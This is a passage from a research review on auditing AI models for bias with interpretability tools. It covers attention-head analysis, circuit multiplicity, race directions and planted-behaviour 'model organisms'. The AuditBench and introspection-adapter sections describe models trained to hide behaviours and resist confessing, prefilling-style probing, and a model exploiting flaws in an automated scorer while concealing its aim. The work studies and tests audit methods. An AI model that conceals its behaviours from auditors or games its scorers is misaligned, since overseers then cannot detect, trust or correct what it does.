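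For Llama's credit ratings, the test with names shows that some inputs can trigger the response. Saul-7B's slope of 20 points lacks this support, because neither input test found a gap of that size in the same direction. The slope is a reason to look for an input that produces the bias, but it does not by itself show that the bias would harm defendants.

### Audit data that share the training data's bias

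Steering requires the auditor to choose a concept to test. An auditor who does not know which cue a model has misused can start from the model's errors, even if the audit data contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for image classifiers. One of its tests uses pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background, water or land, matches the bird in 95% of the training images.

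The method first splits the activations for each class into a small number of visual concepts, such as feathers or waves, each present in an amount that is zero or greater. It then examines the misclassified images. A classifier that relies on the background will miss waterbirds on land and will mistake landbirds on water for waterbirds. For each error, the auditor calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the activations **a** so as to reduce the error *L* fastest, and takes one step of size *d*:

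**a**′ = **a** − *d*∇*L*(**a**)

If water is the misused cue, this step should add the concept of water to the missed waterbirds and remove it from the landbirds mistaken for them. A concept's bias score is the average of two numbers:

- among missed members of the class, the share in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off
- among images wrongly assigned to the class, the share in which the step switches the concept off, minus the share in which it switches it on

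With values of 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as biased. They chose this threshold on datasets whose biases they knew, including the birds, and then applied it unchanged to photographs of celebrities. The classifier there had to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in its training data were women.

Switching off the suspect concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%. Switching off the same number of random concepts lowered it slightly, to 43.7%. For the celebrities, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the effect of switching off random concepts varied so much that the comparison is less decisive. The suspect concepts in that test corresponded only weakly to gender and seemed to capture the length and shape of hair. They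 may be proxies for gender, or separate cues that also mislead the classifier.

The method needs no labels for the background or for gender, but it needs the correct class of each image and enough errors to analyse. The 5% of birds on the wrong background provide many of those errors. In the lender's 200 records, where income and postcode coincide completely, neither model would make an error that revealed which cue it used. The method would also miss a bias in the labels, because predictions that reproduce it do not count as errors.

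## Can two internal explanations fit the same model equally well?

Suppose an auditor with internal access finds that one part of a network is more active whenever the model gives a biased answer. That part may carry the bias. But if biased answers are also shorter than other answers, or use different words, the part may be responding to length or wording instead. Both explanations would fit the activations the auditor observed.

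Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, met this problem when checking a method for removing social bias from language models. The method, which Han and colleagues published in 2026 as DiffHeads, looks for bias in attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another. Alam tested it on Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 784 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. It has five steps:

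1. Ask the model to play a character and choose between two social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Some prompts ask for a direct answer and others for step-by-step reasoning.
2. Label an answer unfair if it picks a group, and fair if it declines or hedges.
3. Score every head on the unfair answers and again on the fair ones.
4. Select the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones. Alam compared the top 20 in each ranking, which left ten heads in each model.
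5. Switch those heads off.

A head's score for an answer is the average, over the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), of

max(0, **o** · **v**)²

where **o** is what the head adds to the activations at that token and **v** is a direction of length 1, calculated from the start of the answer. Alam points out a circularity here, since each head helps to produce the direction against which the method measures it.

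### Bias or response length?

Picking a group takes few words, while declining to pick one usually comes with an explanation. Qwen's unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and its fair ones 105. To check whether the heads might be responding to length, Alam ignored the labels and used the same scores to compare long answers with short ones.

The two comparisons identified almost the same heads. Across all heads, the difference in activity between unfair and fair answers correlated with the difference between long and short answers at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Heads that were more active in unfair answers tended to be more active in short ones. Four other checks, all correlational, also supported the length explanation.

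However, the data contained few long unfair answers and few short fair ones, much as the lender's records had no steady incomes outside postcode N. Alam therefore asked Qwen the same 60 questions with two new instructions, one for a detailed explanation and one for a single short sentence. The table shows how the score of the ten selected heads correlated with length and with the unfair label under each prompt.

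| Prompt | Answers | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Step by step | 40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Detailed | 60 | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| Terse | 60 | −0.03 | 0.73 |

(The paper's text gives 0.69 for the last figure.) With all 220 answers pooled, the score still correlated with length at −0.758. But under the terse prompt, where answers averaged ten tokens, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score. Alam concluded that the length explanation was wrong.

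The choice of prompt explained the most variance, at 64%, compared with 52% for length and label together. The terse prompt (answers averaging about 10 tokens) and the step-by-step prompt (about 384) both raised the score, while the detailed prompt (about 165) lowered it. A head that responded to length could not produce this pattern. Alam could not determine which property of the prompts was responsible, because their wording and the format of the answers changed together.

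The correlation with the unfair label does not show that the heads respond to bias, either, because they may respond to any mention of a social group. Under the terse prompt, all 47 unfair answers named a group and 12 of the 13 fair answers did not, so the label and the mention of a group correlated at 0.95. This is partly by definition, because the labelling rule calls an answer unfair only if it names a group. The rest comes from the model's short refusals, which use phrases such as "not determined by gender" that name no group. Length and the label together explained 55% of the variance in the terse answers, and length and the mention of a group explained 53%. No analysis of these answers can separate the two explanations.

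Alam suggests giving the model fixed candidate answers and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. If the candidates included refusals that name both groups, an auditor might be able to tell whether the heads respond to choosing a group or only to mentioning one.

### Switching off the "bias heads"

If the selected heads cause bias, switching them off should reduce the number of unfair answers. Alam tested this on 80 new questions. The original description of DiffHeads leaves the direction **v** unclear, so Alam used two versions of the score, which selected largely different heads.

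| Heads switched off | Unfair answers, Qwen | Unfair answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% |
| Selected with **v** from the last layer | 78% | 58% |
| Selected with **v** from each head's own layer | 87% | 80% |
| Random heads (range over several sets) | 64–100% | 60–89% |

Alam excluded Llama's apparent success, the drop to 58%, and attributed it to damage to the model, because 25 of the 80 answers were impossible to classify, many more than without the intervention. The percentages count only classifiable answers. Counting the others as "not unfair" would have lowered the rate to 40%, and a more badly damaged model would have looked even fairer.

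Researchers often compare their selected heads with a single random set. Here, the results for random heads varied so widely that one such set could have made the method look either excellent or harmful.

A test that finds no benefit may be too weak to detect one, so Alam also switched off heads that scored high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned eight of Qwen's refusals and 13 of Llama's into choices of a group, and no answer changed in the other direction (*p* = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the two models combined). The experiment could therefore detect an effect. But in Qwen, switching off one of the two sets of "bias heads" also removed eight refusals and added none. Alam takes this as a sign that the method finds heads involved in refusing, whichever label it starts from.

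The study shows that the selection procedure gives no reason to call these heads "bias heads", but it does not rule out bias in attention heads. It used 60 questions to select heads, where the original used 2,516, and it ran compressed versions of both models, so a small benefit could have disappeared.

### Several circuits in one network

Better data might resolve Alam's case. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual criteria for a good internal explanation can accept several explanations that contradict each other, even when researchers can inspect every part of the network.

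Many such explanations are circuits, subsets of the network's parts and connections that reproduce its behaviour on their own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, contains a small example that can easily be adapted to the lender. Suppose Model 4 has two internal units. Unit A is on if the applicant has a steady income, unit B is on if the postcode is N, and the model approves anyone for whom at least one unit is on. In the 200 records, the units are always both on or both off.

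To test a circuit, the auditor switches off everything outside it and checks whether the decisions stay the same.

| Circuit | Decisions on the 200 records | Neither feature, auditor turns A on | Neither feature, auditor turns B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | All reproduced | Approve | Refuse |
| B alone | All reproduced | Refuse | Approve |
| A and B | All reproduced | Approve | Approve |
| Model 4 itself | | Approve | Approve |

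All three circuits pass the test on the records. If an auditor switched off B and saw no change, they would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores postcode, because A was enough to produce the same decisions. Turning on each unit separately distinguishes the circuits, because only the circuit with both units then predicts what Model 4 will do. Preferring the smallest circuit would not identify the right one, since A alone and B alone are equally small.

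In this example, changing the application would also reveal the postcode's role. If both units were copies of the income field, an auditor could discover the second pathway only by changing the activations. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the candidate circuits.

Méloux and colleagues counted the candidate explanations for a tiny network that computes XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked at which logical operation, such as AND or OR, each unit in a circuit might perform, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

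Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the activations. XOR can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which involve different steps. To test a candidate algorithm, researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

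As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at scale has to show why.

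The test for algorithms also depends on an assumption about how a network's activations correspond to an algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may match activations to steps in any way they like, then under reasonable conditions any network matches any algorithm. The test is informative only if they restrict the matching, for instance by assuming that networks store concepts as linear directions in their activations.

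Some methods find explanations in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. An auditor who probes a lending model for race can run the same comparison to see how much of the probe's success comes from the model's training.

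### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

If several explanations all let an auditor predict and control the model, the auditor may not need to know which is true just to work out which applicants Model 4 will approve. But the true explanation matters when the audit's standard forbids a particular internal step, such as guessing an applicant's group.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering D after "A B C D … A B C". Some prompts used common tokens and others rare ones. The circuits looked specialised for one kind of token, but connections found with either kind also worked for the other. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers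 call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

The researchers also trained small networks that did use different parts for two different rules. Their tests detected this, so the finding is not just a failure to notice such a difference. But the tests could miss an accuracy advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and they did not cover features inside a component.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analyst's choices and reached a less reassuring result. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write compatible statements of that logic for GPT-2 small, an older language model, on one standard task, completing a sentence such as "After Ana and Ben arrived, Ben gave a key to" with the right name.

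Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and used a fixed program to turn each resulting circuit into a short statement. About half of the combinations produced a statement. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next, at 28%, to late layers. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and only the layers they pointed to, lowered disagreement to 27%. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the agreement is not due to chance alone.

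These circuits were not interchangeable, either. They succeeded and failed on the same examples barely more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This does not refute the finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues, because many of Mahale's circuits were poor explanations. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest gave the right answer about half the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore between circuits that fit the model badly, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that mostly worked.

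Poor circuits are still a practical risk for an auditor if standard software produces them. Mahale proposes that a provider list the defensible settings and report how many lead to the same statement. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings would have to agree, but here 41% did. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for something similar in research papers. None of the ten papers they first examined had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests working out when different methods should at least agree with each other, a more modest goal than finding the one true explanation.

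### Race directions that depend on the prompt

An explanation can pass an intervention test on one kind of input and fail on another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2B to make admissions decisions about fictional university applicants whose names suggested their race. The model favoured white and Asian applicants, and telling it not to discriminate made the bias worse.

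Nguyen and Tan then searched the activations for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions (out of 2,048) along which replacing one applicant's values with another's should affect the decision the same way as swapping their names. At the best layer, the replacement did so 85% of the time. Giving every applicant the average values along these directions reduced the bias by more than half in admissions, and the same method reduced it by 38% in hiring.

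The next test was whether directions found in admissions would work elsewhere. The bias score, which runs from 0 (no difference) to 50, measures how much decisions differ when only a person's stated or suggested race changes.

| New setting | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
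| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

Only the transfer to hiring worked well. With the bulleted list, the model's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%, which leaves little room for bias. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the model's entire activation reduced the bias almost as much (to 5.1), so the race directions added little. The results for a second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, were weaker.

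The explanations "these directions represent race" and "these directions represent race in profiles written as running text" fitted the original admissions tests equally well, but the result with the bulleted list supports the narrower one. A direction can transfer to new kinds of text. The race direction that Karvonen and Marks derived from invented scenarios also worked on real résumés. But an auditor who finds a race direction should test it on the prompts the lender uses.

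### Explanations that miss an unknown cue

All of these researchers knew which concept they were looking for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when an auditor does not know this. Post hoc explanations are summaries, produced after training, of what influenced a model's output. The paper tests three kinds: maps of the important parts of an image, scores for the influence of a chosen concept, and lists of the most influential training images.

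The researchers trained image classifiers to depend on an irrelevant cue. In one test, the models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the training images of children before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. A model counted as dependent if adding the cue switched more than 85% of other images to the associated class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

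The maps and concept scores could reveal the tag or the stripes when the auditor knew the cue and looked at images that contained it, but they were less effective for the blur. When the auditor did not know the cue and saw only ordinary images, none of the methods reliably distinguished a model that relied on the cue from a normal one. The maps could also highlight a cue that the model ignored. In a study with 200 people, participants who had not been told about the possible cues could not use any of the explanations to detect the problem.

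*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to rely on an artificial patch and misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. A map of the important regions in one of these sheep images cannot highlight a missing patch, so the auditor has to look at the training images.

These results concern older methods and image classifiers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon proposed another way to compare explanations when the cue is unknown, and argued that some of them may work after all.

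More recent methods search for candidate cues and then test them. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read training examples without their labels and write short programs to detect recurring patterns. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then tested whether removing a pattern changed the classifier's output. For classifiers of positive and negative reviews, they found patterns that correlated with the label but none that the classifiers used, so a method that relied on correlation alone would have raised false alarms.

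This partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because nobody has to name the cue in advance. But one step requires examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label differs from the usual one. If a cue and a label always coincided, no such examples would exist, and the method would discard the cue before testing it.

### Does internal evidence need behavioural support?

Because internal explanations can be wrong in these ways, researchers disagree about how much they are worth without support from the model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that people can understand. It predicts that decision-makers would not take expensive measures, such as withdrawing a model, if a probe suggested that the model was deceptive but nobody could point to a harmful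 action. The essay is about AI systems that may be working against their developers, but the argument also applies to bias.

This claim is about what will persuade people, not about what is true. Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal methods, such as helping to find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves or supporting one interpretation of something it has already done. The essay also warns that an auditor who searches hard enough might make any model look bad.

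Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that internal analysis could reveal a model's reliance on a fragile shortcut before the shortcut causes a failure. They say the claims from such analysis must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to count as evaluation, and acknowledge that many current claims fall short.

A model that translates English into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could be detecting doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. The training data fit both explanations. A sentence about a female doctor would separate them, because only a neuron that detects doctors should respond.

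In practice, the next step under either position is often to turn the internal finding into a prediction about behaviour and test it. The "bias heads" failed that test. Alam's results also show that behavioural evidence needs checking, since the one apparent reduction in bias came from a damaged model.

The positions differ on cases where behaviour reveals no difference, such as Model 3, which guesses each applicant's group but makes the same decisions as Model 1. Under Lee and colleagues' approach, an auditor would look for a prediction about the future. The auditor could retrain copies of Model 3 on new data and count how often the separate branches for the two groups start to give different decisions. But if the audit's standard forbids the guess itself, only internal evidence can support the finding.

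The lender could then reply that the stored activation is a record of whether the postcode is N, not a guess about the applicant's group. Both descriptions give the activation the same value for every applicant, so changing the inputs or the activations can't show which is right. Training records might help if they showed that the developer had trained that part of the network to predict group membership.

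## Do auditors with internal access find planted biases more often?

An auditor who concludes that Model 3's stored activation is a guess about group membership cannot check that conclusion against a known answer. To test audit methods, researchers therefore train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to an auditor who does not know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditor identifies it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice in biology laboratories.

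Running the same audit with and without internal tools shows what the tools add. So far, the tools have helped auditors find some planted behaviours but not others, and have sometimes misled auditors.

### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, show in most answers, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. With one of the behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

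Each behaviour exists in four versions. The researchers taught it through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by also showing it confessions marked as bad. Models that were also shown the marked confessions confessed less.

The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool from three classes:

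- Black-box tools change how the agent prompts the model. The agent can write the first words of the model's answer, for example, or have the model continue a plain text outside the chat format.
- Scaffolded black-box tools use a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts of this kind, and return all the answers together.
- White-box tools read or change activations. They include steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, as well as the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network directly into words, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

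At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Black-box prompting tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (writing the start of the answer) | 51.6% |
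| Scaffolded user sampling (having the model write the user's messages) | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools use the same sampling methods as the unscaffolded ones, so the gain of about 20 points came from asking more and better questions. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

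The effect of the five internal (white-box) tools depended on how the researchers trained the model. When they used documents and the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they used example conversations instead of documents, the rate barely changed (33.5% to 34.4%). With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

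*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer internal tool, an addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own learned behaviours. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours. When they attached it to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with the 53% they reported for the best earlier tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected some of their AuditBench models and rerun their tests, and the agent now succeeds 58.0% of the time with scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

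### Finding a fault or choosing between explanations

Succeeding on AuditBench is easier than deciding between two explanations. An auditor of the lender could include both "it responds to income" and "it responds to postcode" among ten guesses and succeed whichever was true. Every AuditBench model also has a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

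One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the version that was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

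None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling helped because the model wrote user messages that mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent then changed only the user's AI company in its prompts and compared how the model responded. In both cases, the agent got a hypothesis from the tool and tested it with ordinary prompting.

Relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right explanation. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries of test conversations that described this directly, but interpreted the enthusiasm as an attempt to please the user. Steering models towards honesty caused a different error. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead.

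The introspection adapter also did poorly at revealing why a model behaves as it does. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a model trained to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system through 52 separate habits. The model reported 16 of them, compared with two without the adapter, but never stated that it was trying to get high scores. An auditor who had only this list could not tell whether the habits were unrelated quirks or served a single hidden aim.

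### Clinical models biased by sex, age or race

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted biases much closer to those a fairness audit looks for. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases:

- If the patient is a woman, diagnose rheumatoid arthritis.
- If the patient is young (19, 23 or 28), choose aggressive treatment.
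- If the patient is Asian, choose a low dose or a mild drug.

A high rate of low doses for Asian patients would not prove that a model had learned the third bias, since it might prescribe low doses to everyone. The researchers therefore used two test sets of 50 questions for each bias. In the trigger set the patient belongs to the group in question, and in the counterfactual set the patient does not. For a model *M*, they measured

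- *r*(*M*) = share of trigger questions on which *M* gives the biased answer
- *r*<sub>c</sub>(*M*) = share of counterfactual questions on which *M* gives the biased answer

A model qualified only if *r* was high and *r*<sub>c</sub> was low. For example, a model that chose the low dose for 70% of Asian patients would qualify if it chose that dose for 25% of other patients, but not if it chose it for 70% of them. Of 603 candidates, 163 qualified.

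| Planted bias | Required *r* | Permitted *r*<sub>c</sub> | Models that passed | Biased answers whose written reasoning used the characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | at least 60% | at most 30% | 61 | 79% |
| Sex | at least 75% | at most 5% | 59 | 44% |
| Age | at least 60% | at most 30% | 43 | 9% |

The auditor, another AI agent, started with ten of the model's answers: three from the trigger set, two from the counterfactual set and five to general medical questions. Some young patients need aggressive treatment, so a biased answer can also be correct. This let Wang and colleagues make the three groups of answers about equally accurate, which prevented the auditor from finding the bias just by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. The auditor could then write its own cases and, in some tests, use an internal tool. A language model scored the auditor's conclusion from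 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true description of the bias.

With prompting alone, auditors recovered the race bias best, followed by sex and then age. The models' written reasoning largely explains this order. Across the 163 models, how often the reasoning used the patient's race, sex or age correlated with the auditor's score at 0.79. The researchers had trained the models only on answers, so the training did not teach them to reveal or hide the bias in their reasoning.

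The three internal tools were honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and the Jacobian lens, which refines the logit lens by accounting for changes in how the network represents information from layer to layer. All three raised the scores for race. They tended to hinder the audit for age, where steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points. The tools therefore helped with the bias that the models already mentioned most often, but not with the one for which an auditor most needed an alternative to the models' written reasoning.

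One race-biased model had to choose a dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. It picked the lowest and explained that a patient from Asia might process the drug differently for genetic reasons. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller". Auditors without the lens described only dangerous departures from standard care, while an auditor with it identified underdosing. The average score rose from 3.44 to 4.44 with the lens.

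The researchers had trained the model to prefer low doses for Asian patients regardless of the appropriate amount, so we know the true explanation for this answer. An auditor who saw only the answer could not dismiss the model's stated reason, which sounds legitimate, but could test it by asking about drugs whose correct dose does not depend on ancestry.

In the audit of one age-biased model, steering lowered the average score from 3.11 to 1.00, the lowest possible. When a question mentioned a patient taking valproic acid, the steered model invented a lithium treatment. The auditor suspected that the model was linking bipolar disorder to lithium, spent one entire run on that theory, and never tested age in any run.

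The researchers chose these individual models as illustrations. Auditors without an internal tool also stopped early, using an average of 3.4 of their 15 turns. A more persistent auditor might have found more of the age biases by prompting alone.

### Pando: recovering a hidden decision rule

If a model states its real reasons when asked, an internal tool may seem useful only because the auditor did not ask. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by setting in advance how truthfully each model would explain itself.

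They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each input has ten fields, and each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule that shares no field with the real one. For example, a model in the last group might decide by the car's age but give its colour as the reason.

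The auditor received ten randomly chosen inputs, the audited model's decisions on them and, in most tests, the output of one tool. One language model used this information to propose a rule, and another used the rule to predict the audited model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows how often these predictions were correct.

| Added to the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations taught | False explanations |
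|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| No tool, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked best. When they were missing or false, gradients and relevance patching improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Both methods estimate how strongly each input field affects the choice between yes and no.

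The benefit was larger when auditors had to identify what the model responds to. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the auditor named the fields in the rule, deducting for missing and wrong fields. Among models that had learned no explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Auditors often identified the right fields but not the exact cutoffs, such as the price above which the model refuses a car.

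The logit lens failed because it mostly detected information that the model had, whether or not the model used it. The same problem applies to probes. In an analysis of 80 models, which field the lens was reading explained 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether that field belonged to the rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, whether the field belonged to the rule explained another 56%.

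The last row of the table shows a program with no internal access, which takes a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions. Among models with false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching, well inside the margin of error of about 2 points. Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped almost as much as access to the model's internals, just as Koopmans's knowledge about rainfall made a demand curve identifiable.

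High accuracy did not guarantee the right explanation. Wang and colleagues ran the same audit five times on one Pando model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. In one run, the auditor correctly predicted 87% of the model's decisions, but the rule it proposed left out horsepower and relied partly on price, which the model ignored. In the other four runs, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 77%.

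Pando's auditors could not choose their inputs. An auditor with query access could have raised a car's price, kept everything else the same, and seen that the decision did not change. The results therefore show how much internal tools help an auditor who has only a few fixed records. The tools may help less when the auditor can design experiments.

### Are planted biases like learned ones?

Tests on planted biases may exaggerate how well internal tools work. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on that behaviour alone, which may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. A lender's model would acquire a bias gradually, while learning everything else from the same records.

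Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in different ways. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whatever the method. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers mixed the behaviour into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real bias arises.

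These models had only about a billion weights each, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. The best results also generally came from comparing the model with the planted behaviour to a version without it, and an auditor of a real lender will seldom have an unbiased copy of the lender's model.

Unnatural training can favour black-box tools too. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, reports that AuditBench models trained on documents sometimes repeat them unprompted. References to the fictional AI system or its maker appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 outputs. Those outputs came from a smaller set of Qwen-based models, not the Llama models in AuditBench's main results, but the Llama results show a similar pattern. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on Llama models trained on documents. Its advantage largely disappeared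 on those trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. A model that had learned a bias from loan records would have no document describing the bias to repeat.

How realistic a test needs to be depends on its purpose. The discussion of the online post *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which set an upper limit on how hard a problem could be, from models that should resemble real cases. AuditBench's models are trained not to confess, which suits a worst-case test. A bias learned from lending records would not normally come with training to conceal it, so AuditBench may be harder in that respect than an ordinary fairness audit.

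### When the training damages the model

Planting a behaviour can also harm a model in unrelated ways. Arcadia Alignment found that most of the altered models it tested followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the originals. Commenters replied that much of this evidence was weak, partly because some of the models were not meant to be ordinary assistants.

AuditBench had a clearer defect in its training data. An average of 11.2% of the examples for the stronger training against confession had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The models therefore learned to finish an answer and then write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst case, the share of answers with this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

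Wang and colleagues studied whether such damage affects audits. They measured each model's general knowledge, the quality of its conversation, and how closely its reasoning and activations resembled the original model's. A judge could tell the reasoning of 80 Pando models from the original's about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers retrained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, this fell to about 55%.

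They then compared audits of the 80 models before and after retraining. After controlling for the complexity of the rule, changes in the four measures explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's results changed. The lens improved most on models that regained the most knowledge and conversational ability. Across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge. Pando's poor result for the logit lens may therefore be partly due to its models' loss of knowledge and conversational ability.

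More realistic training often made behaviours harder to read, but less damaged models were easier to read with the logit lens. Although models with planted biases are trained unnaturally, an auditor cannot assume that a tool will do worse on real models.

The clinical models show no single pattern either. Among models with the race bias, those with higher medical accuracy had more relevant words in the Jacobian lens (correlation 0.49). Among models with the sex bias, those that were better at conversation had fewer (−0.40). These results are all correlations, and the training method may have affected both a model's condition and how visible its bias was.

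Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by blending the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *q W*<sub>biased</sub>

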